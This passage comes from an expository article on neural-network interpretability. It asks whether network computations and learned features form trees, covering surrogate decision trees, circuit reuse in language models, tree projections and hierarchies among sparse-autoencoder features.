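The written-out computation tree has the same weakness. If the engineer forces *p* to 1 in the network, it approves exactly the applicants who have a permanent job. In the tree, forcing only the copy of *p* under *f* to 1 gives 3 wrong answers, and forcing only the copy under *g* gives 6. The edit under *f* can also make *f* and *g* both 1, which no value of *p* could do in the network.

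The decision tree alone doesn't show whether the network uses one part or two for the tree's two guarantor tests. Another network could have one unit that approves low earners with guarantors and a separate unit that approves high earners with high debts and guarantors. This network would give the same answers on all 16 inputs, and the same tree would describe it. Switching off its low-earner unit would have exactly the same effect as editing one copy of the guarantor test in the tree. Distinguishing the two cases requires intervening on the network or inspecting its parts.

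### How fast the copies multiply

With four inputs, the repetition adds one test, but it can add far more, as it does for parity. The parity of a list of yes-or-no inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single input changes the parity, so a decision tree has to test every input on every path, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests for *n* inputs. A diagram whose branches can rejoin only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs one test for the first input and two for each later one, or 2*n* − 1 in all.

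| Inputs | Tests in a decision tree | Tests in a rejoining diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 19 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 39 |

Vidal and Ferry give two examples of what rejoining diagrams can express compactly and trees cannot: parity-like patterns and conditions on how many inputs are 1.

Parity is nevertheless an ideal computation tree if "these two values differ" counts as a single step. A network could compare the first two inputs, compare the result with the third, and continue in this way. For ten inputs that takes nine steps, and each result goes into only one later step. If the only available steps are AND, OR and NOT, however, "*a* differs from *b*" becomes

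(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

and each of the two values now goes into two places. Whether a computation is a tree can therefore depend on what the person describing it counts as one step.

Complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, has a standard version of this contrast. A Boolean circuit is a directed acyclic graph of AND, OR and NOT operations (interpretability uses "circuit" differently). A formula is a circuit in which each operation's result goes to only one place. An expression written on a single line is a formula, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ have to appear twice in the loan rule: (*x*₁ AND *x*₂ AND *x*₃) OR (NOT (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND *x*₄).

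For the parity of ten inputs, the chain of nine comparisons makes a circuit with 27 AND and OR operations. Writing that chain out as a formula takes 1,534 mentions of the inputs. Repeatedly splitting the inputs into two groups of roughly equal size instead gives a formula with only 112. Valeriy Khrapchenko proved that every formula for the parity of *n* inputs has at least *n*² mentions, so none can have fewer than 100 here. The formula with 112 mentions is shorter because it describes a different computation. If the network works through its inputs in a chain, only the long formula follows its steps, although both match its outputs.

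### The replication problem

Researchers who grow decision trees from data ran into these copies in the 1980s. In *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, Pagallo called this the replication problem and illustrated it with a rule that holds if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both true, or if *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅ are all true. The smallest decision tree for this rule tests *x*₁ and then *x*₂. If either test fails, the tree still has to check the other three inputs, so the tests for those inputs appear twice, for a total of eight tests.

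The copies also make the tree harder to learn. Examples that satisfy the second half of the rule are split across branches, and the learning algorithm must find the same sequence of tests in each branch using only the examples there. With too few examples, it chooses a wrong test or stops growing the tree too early. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* describes the same difficulty in decision trees for analysing sentences, which cannot reunite examples that belong together once they have been split.

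Pagallo's remedy was to let the tree test combinations of inputs. If "*x*₁ and *x*₂" is a single test, the copies disappear and four tests are enough. If "*x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅" is also a single test, two are enough. The FRINGE algorithm finds such combinations automatically. It grows an ordinary tree, combines the last two tests before each "yes" leaf, adds these combinations to the available tests, and grows a new tree. It repeats this until it finds no new combinations. In one experiment, the rule was an OR of ten different ANDs, and the final tree had one test for each AND. *Boolean feature discovery in empirical learning* (Pagallo and Haussler, 1990) continues this work.

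FRINGE was less successful with parity. It found an exact tree for four inputs, but with five it did little better than ordinary tree growing. When all combinations of inputs are equally likely, knowing a single input doesn't help predict the parity of the whole list, so the algorithm has no good starting point.

The combinations that FRINGE adds resemble the hidden units of a network. A tree for the loan network needs only three tests if it can test *p* directly. It tests *p* first, then the permanent job or the guarantor. Switching *g* off now corresponds to a single edit to the tree. However, *p* itself then needs an explanation, which may also involve reuse in a larger network.

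### Turning a whole network into a tree

A surrogate tree usually gets some of a network's outputs wrong, but a network can also be converted into a decision tree that reproduces its outputs exactly. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a general construction, which is easiest to follow for ReLU networks. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on and passes along its weighted sum, or off and passes along zero. For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The tree therefore tests the neurons one at a time, and each leaf holds the linear formula for one pattern.

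Each neuron's test in the first layer compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. In later layers, a neuron's test depends on which earlier neurons were on, so the same neuron has different tests on different branches. In the loan network, the test for *f* is *x*₃ − 1 > 0 if *p* is off, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 > 0 if *p* is on. The three neurons give a tree with seven tests and eight leaves. Several of these tests always have the same answer on the 16 possible inputs, and removing them leaves the three-test tree that begins with *p*.

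The tree's depth equals the number of hidden neurons, and with ReLU each level doubles the number of branches, so larger networks produce enormous trees. Aytekin notes that 64 neurons in the first layer alone would give at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. With smooth activation functions, the exact tree would need infinitely many branches at each neuron. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, but describes finding and storing all the pieces as a challenge.

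Many of the branches are unreachable because earlier answers rule them out. Aytekin trained a small network to approximate *y* = *x*² and converted it into a tree with 16 leaves, of which only 5 remained after he removed redundant tests. The smaller tree showed that the network had not learned the symmetry of the curve. For another small network, which separated two crescents of points, the cleaned tree stored 39 numbers and the network only 15. The tree still required less arithmetic, because each input followed only one path. Aytekin calls the tree an "unfolding" of the network.

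In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (2023), Chang, Dahlin and colleagues build only the reachable branches of the tree. They proved that if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed, the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. But the exponent in their bound increases with the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the bound doesn't rule out an enormous tree for a network that takes in thousands of pixels. They worked with two simulated control tasks, driving a car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Using the trees made verification up to 21 times faster for the car's controller and up to twice as fast for the pole's, but this verification didn't require anyone to read the trees.

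The RENTT algorithm saves still more space by building only the branches that a given set of data uses. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from smaller experiments that RENTT would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, compared with at least 2 × 10²³ gigabytes for an earlier exact method. RENTT's tree is exact on the data used to build it, but a new input may need a missing branch, which the program then has to add using the original network. Monke and colleagues consider the trees too complex to understand directly, since each test can involve every input. They use them instead to calculate how much each input contributes to an output.

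These exact trees contain more information about what happens inside a network than TREPAN's do, because each path records which neurons are on. But a single neuron corresponds to many nodes, so changing one of its weights can alter tests throughout the tree. The title of Aytekin's paper is true of what networks compute, but it doesn't follow that a network contains a separate part for each node of the tree.

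### Labels, keys and decision graphs

The simplest fix is to keep the tree and give copies of the same part the same label. If both guarantor tests are labelled *g*, a reader knows that switching *g* off affects both. The labels have to come from the network, because the same tree could describe a network with one guarantor unit or one with two. Labelling also doesn't make the tree smaller. The decision tree for the parity of ten inputs would still have 512 tests of the last input, all with the same label.

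Biologists use both copies and joins in identification keys, which are series of questions that lead a reader to the name of a plant or animal. In some keys, the same species appears at the end of several branches, much like a labelled copy. In others, several routes lead to the same question partway through. Biologists call both arrangements reticulation. Shared questions are easy to print if each answer is followed by the number of the next question, but awkward in an indented layout, where each question must appear directly below the answer that leads to it. Reticulation generally makes a key easier to use, though it may reduce the average chance of a correct identification.

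A decision graph or decision diagram is the machine-learning equivalent of a key with shared questions. Like a decision tree, it starts with one question, but different branches can lead to the same later question. For the loan network, the diagram needs four tests instead of five, because both routes for applicants who fail the basic check lead to one guarantor test. Switching *g* off then takes one edit, and the edited diagram agrees with the network on all 16 inputs.

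Ron Kohavi introduced one kind of decision graph in 1994 to deal with replication and the scattering of examples. *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification* (2022) describes a method for building it. The algorithm chooses an order for the questions, grows a tree with the same question at every node on a given level, and merges subtrees that match. It also merges subtrees that are merely compatible, assuming that a branch without data behaves like its counterpart in the other subtree. The order matters, because the diagram for the loan network needs seven tests instead of four if the questions about the job and the guarantor come first.

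Decision graphs remain less common than trees because they are harder to learn. Any group of branches could be merged, and an algorithm that waits too long to merge may already have made poor splits. *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* (Florio, Martins and colleagues, 2022) uses a general-purpose optimization program to choose the questions and the links together. This took effort comparable to finding the best tree, and the diagrams were smaller and more accurate. An algorithm in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) can either split a group of examples or merge two groups as it goes. Florio and colleagues cite earlier work by Chorowski and Zurada that used decision diagrams as surrogates for neural networks.

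A decision graph fitted to a network's outputs can still misdescribe the network. For a fixed order of questions, merging every matching subtree always gives the same diagram for the same function, however the network computes it. The network with two separate guarantor units would therefore get a diagram with only one guarantor test, and the tree with two copies of that test would be more faithful.

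Decision graphs also send each input along a single path, whereas the loan network computes *f* and *g* for every applicant. If an engineer forces *f* to 1, the network approves everyone. The nearest edit in the diagram is to replace the job test with "approve", but only applicants who pass the basic check reach that test, so the six inputs that fail the check and have no guarantor are still refused. No change to the job test alone can fix this, because the diagram follows only one of the two routes, while the network adds the results of both. An explanation that gets this intervention right has to show *f* and *g* side by side, both fed by *p* and both feeding *y*.

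## Shared circuits in trained networks

The loan network reuses *p* because its designer built it that way. Training involves no such design, so only experiments can show whether trained networks also reuse parts.

Researchers can't tell from a transformer's wiring alone whether its computation is tree-like, because the residual stream links every component to all later ones even before training. They have to find out which of those links matter for a particular behaviour.

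"Reuse" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a part or to a result. A pocket calculator uses the same adding circuit for every sum, but when it works out (2 + 3) × (4 + 5), each sum goes into only one later step, so the calculation is still a tree. A calculation breaks the one-parent rule when two later steps use the same result during the same run. Much of the evidence on trained networks concerns parts that recur across inputs or tasks, like the adding circuit, and less of it concerns what happens within a single run.

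### Six tasks and five models

The broadest measurements come from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one of Qwen3. The six tasks were:

- two-digit addition
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi with the right name
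- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object
- easy school science questions
- hard school science questions

They used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits, and 200 others to measure accuracy.

They looked for circuits at two levels. The coarser level treats attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. (An MLP block contains a layer's neurons and processes each word fragment separately.) The finer level uses the single neurons inside the MLP blocks, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of those.

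Li and Subramani paired each example with a corrupted version that has a different answer, for instance with the two names swapped. They then estimated how much each part matters:

score = (activation on corrupted input − activation on original input) · average gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes when the activation changes slightly. The method, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs, which gives an estimate for every part without a separate patching run for each. A second method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the same kind of difference by a modified gradient.

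In the main results, an example's circuit consists of the 10% of parts with the highest scores, and a task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. Reuse within a task is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over the task's examples. If 21 of the 24 parts in an example's circuit are in the task's circuit, reuse for that example is 87.5%.

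Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit is specific to its task by setting its outputs to zero and measuring how far accuracy on the task fell. They then subtracted the average fall on the same task when they zeroed the other five tasks' circuits instead. The difference is the specificity gap. They also measured the overlap between circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either.

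| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean overlap between two tasks | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Mostly the same components matter on every example of a task, and they also matter for the other tasks. With circuits found by EAP-IG, switching off another task's circuit did almost as much damage as switching off the task's own. By contrast, few neurons recur across a task's examples, and switching off those that do hurts that task far more than the others. Only the two sets of science questions have neuron circuits that overlap much.

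In one of the Llama models, 17 components, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, belonged to all six task circuits that EAP-IG found. One of the heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker. Another attends to the digits in addition problems, to "true" and "false" in the logic task, and to the names in the name task, so it seems to do a similar job in each.

Reuse within a task also depends on how strict the definition is. Mean reuse under EAP-IG falls from above 80% to 38.5% if a component must appear in the circuits of all 1,000 examples. In OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, a strict version of the measure peaked early in training and then declined.

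### Why components and neurons give different answers

Part of the difference comes from how many parts there are to choose from. Each Gemma model has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, and an example's circuit has 24 parts. EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks so highly that they make up 93.5% of the task circuits in one Gemma model and 98.5% in the other. Two circuits made up entirely of 24 MLP blocks would share at least 22 of them, whatever the tasks were. Circuits chosen from hundreds of thousands of neurons can differ far more.

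Superposition may also contribute. An MLP block has thousands of neurons and can represent many features, so two tasks may both need the block but use different features in it. A diagram that draws the block as one node would show reuse where a finer diagram might show two separate parts. A diagram of single neurons may instead understate reuse, because if a network spreads one feature over many neurons, the highest-scoring ones could change from example to example even though the feature stays the same.

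Li and Subramani tested features as the unit of analysis, using publicly available sparse autoencoders on one Gemma model. Reuse within a task averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. The feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits. Most of the improvement in reuse came from addition, where it rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features.

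In the name task, switching off the 256 features that at least half the examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but switching off each example's top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between examples. All the examples may still follow the same procedure with different names, which counting shared parts would not reveal.

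The two methods also produce different circuits. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task and model have an average overlap of only 0.23. This is less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. RelP's component circuits were also less important to the models. Switching them off lowered accuracy more than switching off random components did, by an average of 11% of the original accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG's circuits. The contrast between components and neurons still appeared with both methods, and it also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

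None of these numbers directly measures how tree-like a circuit is. Li and Subramani define a circuit by its parts and take the links between them from the network's wiring. Two circuits with the same parts could use different links, and one might be a tree while the other is not. The tasks they tested also have short answers, and larger models or longer tasks could give different results.

### One circuit for two tasks

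Earlier research had suggested that shared components mean shared procedures. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. One was the name task. In the other, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's colour.

For the name task, the model uses three groups of attention heads in turn. The first detects that a name occurs twice. The second, called inhibition heads, steers the third away from the repeated name. The third, called mover heads, copies the remaining name into the prediction. For the colour task, the first group detects that the question repeats "pencil". Different heads, called content gatherers, pass on which object the question is about, and many of the same mover heads copy the colour.

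Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 were important for both. Merullo and colleagues identified the important heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another while holding other routes fixed. Path patching can therefore test the link between two components, whereas ordinary activation patching tests a component's total effect.

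Merullo and colleagues then used the name circuit to improve GPT-2 Medium's performance on the colour questions. The model had answered only 49.6% of them correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they did not single out the wrong colours. When the researchers forced these heads and one other head from the name circuit to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than the overlap alone.

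It is also evidence of reuse within a single run, because the same few inhibition heads influence several mover heads, and the paths through those mover heads join again at the output prediction. But if a diagram groups all the mover heads into one node, the main steps of the circuit form a chain (detect the repetition, inhibit, copy), which is a tree. The finer diagram correctly shows that someone could switch off one mover head and leave the others working, while the chain cannot represent that change.

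Li and Subramani object that shared components might be needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues had partly addressed this by looking at two other tasks. Only 3 or 4 of the 18 components used to choose a plausible end year for an event were also important for names or colours. Of the 16 components used to recall capital cities, 4 were also important for those tasks, all of them mover heads. These comparisons suggest that the 78% overlap between names and colours is unusual. However, the 78% covers only attention heads, while MLP blocks account for much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found.

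The overlap does not clearly carry over to larger models. The name and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Some of the heads still did similar jobs on both tasks, and a larger model may have several heads that can do the same job.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) found that attention heads chosen using artificial prompts also affected a task in ordinary language. The researchers picked eight heads in the model Pythia-410M because they responded to how often the letters B and C appeared in a prompt. They then gave the model sixteen written reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and asked which state had more support. Switching off the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. A comparison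 with heads important for an unrelated task would be a harder test, given how much removing other tasks' circuits hurt performance in the experiments by Li and Subramani.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attribution graphs give a more detailed view of a single run. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024. They trained a second model with 30 million features to imitate the original's MLP layers. In the graph for a given prompt, the nodes are features and the links are their effects on one another. They removed weak nodes and links, grouped related features by hand, and tested important parts of the diagrams by changing features in the original model.

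When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The two results combine to give 95. The paths start from the same two numbers, separate, and then merge, so a computation tree would have to show each number at least twice.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in very different texts. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where the model has to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It is also active in a table of regularly increasing costs and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The year before that journal's first volume was 1959, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, so the model can get the last digit of the date by adding 6 and 9.

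Lindsey and colleagues tested the citation case by replacing the "6 plus 9" features with features for adding two numbers that end in 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The features therefore do the same job here as in plain arithmetic. This is reuse across inputs, like the calculator's adding circuit, and it does not by itself conflict with a tree for any one prompt.

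The prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" challenges tree-shaped explanations more directly. The model correctly continues with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering "9", but they also feed the steps that multiply 9 by 3. Other features, which detect that the expression has more steps, help the model answer 27 instead of 9. Both uses of "4 + 5" affect the output in the same run, so a tree that gave it only one parent would leave out either the multiplication or the tendency to answer too early.

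The evidence for this case is weaker than for the citation. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graph as suggestive of a general strategy. The "4 + 5" node is also a group of features, and some of them might contribute more to the output "9" while others contribute more to the multiplication. Grouping can make separate features look like one reused component, just as drawing a whole MLP block as one node can.

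How much sharing one finds between languages also depends on whether one counts all active features or only the influential ones. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

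Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out any effect that works by changing where a head attends. One important step in finding opposites seems to work that way. The published cases show that merging and reuse occur, but not how common either is.

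### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Image models also contain paths that join. Olah and colleagues found a four-layer circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored one detects heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step and then feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either direction.

The join at the end fits a computation tree, where separate parts are supposed to combine, but the mutual inhibition does not. In a simplified diagram with three units on each side and one final detector, the two pathways form a tree with seven nodes and six links. Mutual inhibition adds four links, because each of the first two units on either side also acts on the next unit of the opposite pathway. Each of these four units therefore feeds two later units, whose routes merge at the final detector.

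An explanation that left out the inhibition would be wrong about some images, because it would imply that evidence for a left-facing head and evidence for a right-facing head simply add up. Inhibition makes each weaken the other, so the circuit behaves somewhat like "one or the other but not both". Olah and colleagues also note that some parts of a head influence the later detectors without going through either pathway. A diagram with only the left and right pathways omits these routes.

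This account comes mainly from examining the network's weights and what its neurons respond to. When Olah and colleagues published it, they still planned to test it by editing the weights.

### How tree-like is sentence processing?

The strongest evidence that networks compute in a tree-like way comes from Murty and colleagues' tree projections, which are the bracketings of sentences that make the network's representations of phrases depend least on the surrounding words.

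For each phrase, the method adds up the model's final vectors for the words in it, with and without attention to the rest of the sentence. The distance between the two sums is

d = 1 − cos(v, ṽ)

where *v* is the phrase's vector in context and *ṽ* is its vector without the context. If the two point in the same direction, *d* is 0. The tree score compares the best bracketing with an average one:

tree score = mean total distance over all bracketings − total distance for the best bracketing

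The published score averages this over many sentences and uses a fast approximate search. For example, *d* might be 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.5 for "apples fell" in the sentence "red apples fell". Both possible bracketings include the single words and the full sentence, so those terms cancel out. The average is 0.3 and the best is 0.1, so the tree score is 0.2. The subtraction matters because a model that ignored context would have a distance of 0 for every phrase. It would fit every bracketing equally well, so its tree score would be 0.

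A theorem shows that if a tree-structured network gives each phrase its context-free vector *ṽ*, its total error in imitating the transformer is exactly the sum of these distances. The best possible tree-structured network therefore has at most this much error. But the proof allows the network to be as large as necessary, and it does not show that the transformer builds a phrase's vector by combining the vectors of its two halves.

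Murty and colleagues trained encoders (the part of the transformer that reads the input) with two, four or six layers, but only two or four on the smallest data set.

| Data set | Task | Encoders that became more tree-like | Closer to the correct trees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Turn artificial English sentences into logical formulas | 3 of 3 | Yes, all 3 |
| M-PCFGSET | Carry out nested operations on lists | 3 of 3 | Yes, all 3 |
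| GeoQuery | Turn questions about US geography into logical formulas | 1 of 2 | No consistent improvement |

They also tested the trees by adding noise to one word's vector and measuring how much another word's final vector changed. In six of the eight models, the noise had more effect on a word in the same phrase of the tree than on a word equally far away in a different phrase. With random trees, the difference largely disappeared. This is an intervention on the network, but it tests how words influence one another, not what any component computes.

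More tree-like models also tended to generalize better. On COGS and GeoQuery, a training checkpoint's tree score was a better predictor of its accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts than its accuracy on ordinary test examples was. This correlation across checkpoints doesn't establish that tree-like processing caused the better generalization.

The result is less strict than it sounds because Murty and colleagues often blocked outside words only from a certain layer onwards, and they chose that layer to make the trees agree better with the correct ones. In those cases the early layers can mix words freely, so the supposedly context-free vector may already contain information from the rest of the sentence. The score then measures only how self-contained phrases are in the later layers.

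The results were weaker when the models were trained to fill in missing words. The tree score rose in three of five models according to the paper's text, but in only two according to a figure caption. Murty and colleagues suspect that the small amount of data weakened the results.

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) later applied the measure over longer training runs and found that models can learn hierarchical rules long after their performance on familiar examples has levelled off. On a question-formation task, this happened even though the training loss had been flat since about 10,000 steps. Measuring a model when it first appears to have finished learning could therefore miss tree-like processing that develops later. Models of intermediate depth did best.

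*StructLens* (2026) links the words of a text into a maximum spanning tree, which connects all the words through the strongest similarities between their representations without forming loops. Like a dendrogram, such a tree exists whether or not the model's processing is tree-like. The method is useful for other questions, such as whether neighbouring words end up in the same part of the tree.

Tree projections are compatible with the findings about shared components. The tree-structured networks in the theorem apply the same combining function at every node of every sentence. A component performing this function would appear in the circuit for almost any input, but each phrase could still feed into only one larger phrase. High component reuse is therefore not evidence against tree-like sentence processing, nor does a high tree score provide evidence that separate tasks use separate components.

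Researchers can use artificial languages to compare a network with a known ideal procedure. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated from trees. The models came to approximate exact inference, which computes the correct probabilities from the tree's rules, and they learned short-range relations before longer-range ones. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also describes learning in stages, using sentences whose trees can vary in shape. The models learned the hardest shape last. In this shape every branch splits in three, and it made up only about one in 8,000 of the varied training sentences.

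The ideal procedure for filling in a missing word on such a tree reuses intermediate results, so it is not itself a computation tree. The inside-outside algorithm first works upwards, combining evidence from words into evidence about larger phrases, and then works downwards, carrying evidence from the rest of the sentence to the missing word. Suppose phrase A consists of B and C. The upward result for B helps to identify A and also to predict what belongs in C, so two later steps use it. Identifying the symbol at the top of the tree needs only the upward pass, in which each result is used once. Even a network that followed the correct grammar exactly would therefore reuse intermediate results when filling in missing words, which may be another reason why the models that Murty and colleagues trained on that task were less tree-like.

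## Hierarchies among learned features

A network that reuses parts throughout its circuits could still represent concepts that form a taxonomy in which each concept has one parent. Researchers have looked for such hierarchies among the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. Their results depend a good deal on how they train the autoencoder and what they count as a parent.

### Feature splitting and absorption

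A larger dictionary can add new features, but it can also split a smaller dictionary's features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption*, by David Chanin and colleagues, gives the example of a "math" feature that splits into features for algebra, geometry and so on. Splitting suggests a taxonomy, and *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as direct evidence of one, but the broad feature may not survive the split. Cao and colleagues describe cases in which an autoencoder learns separate features for commas and question marks but no parent feature for punctuation marks in general.

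A broad feature that survives may still have gaps. Suppose the activations for the name "Lily" are the sum of two directions at right angles, one for female names and one for that particular name, each with length 1. An autoencoder with one feature per direction needs two active features with a total strength of 2. If its "Lily" feature points along the sum instead, a single active feature with a strength of √2 (about 1.41) gives the same reconstruction. Training penalizes total strength or limits the number of active features, so it favours the single feature. The female-name feature then stays inactive on "Lily" and effectively detects female names other than Lily, an effect called feature absorption.

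Absorption can hide a link in the taxonomy. The activations in this example contain both directions, but anyone who checks which features are active together will conclude that "Lily" is unrelated to female names.

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a response to both problems. They put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest:

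loss = Σₖ ‖x − x̂ₖ‖²

Here x̂ₖ is the reconstruction from the first *m*ₖ features only. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a version for *When Trees Are Not Enough* with *m*ₖ values of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The smallest group has little room for a "Lily" feature, so a female-name feature that doesn't fire on "Lily" would leave an error in that group's reconstruction that later features can't correct. On a standard measure of absorption, where lower is better, this autoencoder scored 12.71 and ordinary ones scored 51.39.

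Grandien and colleagues studied image models and found that the Matryoshka design leaves a milder problem, which they call soft absorption. The parent and child features are now active together, but the parent still tends to be weakly active when the child is strongly active.

### The geometry of hierarchical concepts

Some evidence for hierarchy doesn't rely on sparse autoencoders. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2024) asked how a model encodes the fact that a dog is a kind of mammal. They estimated directions in the Gemma language model for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

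They found that, after a transformation that evens out the variation in the space, the direction for a general concept such as "mammal" is at right angles to the step from it to a more specific concept such as "dog". Moving from "mammal" to "dog" therefore adds information without changing how strongly "mammal" is present. They also found that the members of a simple category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

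*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that both results are "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces. A post with the same title reports that categories made of random, unrelated words also form simplices, and that animal categories do too when the vectors come from an untrained model.

Finding a simplex is no evidence that the model has learned a category, because random points in a high-dimensional space usually form one too. Four points in a plane can never form a tetrahedron, which is a simplex with four corners, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, four randomly chosen points practically always do. Much larger groups of random points also practically always form simplices. A later version of the study added comparisons with random baselines in response to such criticism.

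Even if the right angles reflect something the model has learned, they don't show that each concept has only one parent. The step from "mammal" to "dog" could be at right angles to "mammal", and the step from "pet" to "dog" at right angles to "pet", which would fit a taxonomy where "dog" has two parents.

### What counts as a parent

Researchers who build a hierarchy from learned features usually start with activation coverage, the requirement that a child should be active only when its parent is:

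coverage(p, c) = (inputs on which p and c are both active) / (inputs on which c is active)

If a "tennis racket" feature is active on 200 images and the "tennis" feature is active on 190 of them, the coverage is 0.95. A feature counts as a parent if the coverage exceeds a chosen threshold, and a child can have more than one parent.

Grandien and colleagues built graphs this way from several kinds of autoencoder. For an ordinary one trained on CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions, the graphs had an average of 2,120 features and 3,011 links. A tree over 2,120 features has at most 2,119 links, so at least 892 of the links give a feature an extra parent. The researchers had removed any link that a longer path already implied, so these extra links do not connect features to their grandparents.

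Most of the graphs had only about two levels, and some groupings came from language more than from the images. A Matryoshka autoencoder put swimming pools and billiard tables under the same "pool" feature, presumably because captions use the same word for both. The graph was empty for a matching-pursuit autoencoder, a type that Valérie Costa and colleagues had designed in *From Flat to Hierarchical* to capture hierarchical features. It picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones had not, so similar features are rarely active together. An autoencoder designed for hierarchies can therefore appear to have none if coverage is the only test.

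Coverage can also link unrelated features. Cao and colleagues examined a feature in GPT-2 small that responds mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". By coverage alone, its children included two narrower time features and one that responds to words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is slightly active on those political words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. Another feature was active on 20% of word fragments and had no recognizable meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of most interpretable features that are rarely active.

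Cao and colleagues therefore added a reconstruction condition. It scores a possible parent *p* and child *c* as

S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

The vectors *d*_c and *d*_p are the directions of the two features, and *d*\* is an estimate of the direction of the child's concept. The researchers get this estimate by training a linear classifier to distinguish the word fragments on which the child is active from all others. The score is high only if both features point roughly the same way as the concept. The political feature does, but the time feature does not, so the pair gets a low score.

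The new condition isn't enough by itself either. One of the narrower time features responds to "Monday". A feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matches its direction better than the general time feature does, because the two respond to some of the same word fragments. The coverage condition rules out the prefix feature as a parent, since it doesn't cover the cases in which the "Monday" feature is active.

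### Autoencoders that allow only one parent

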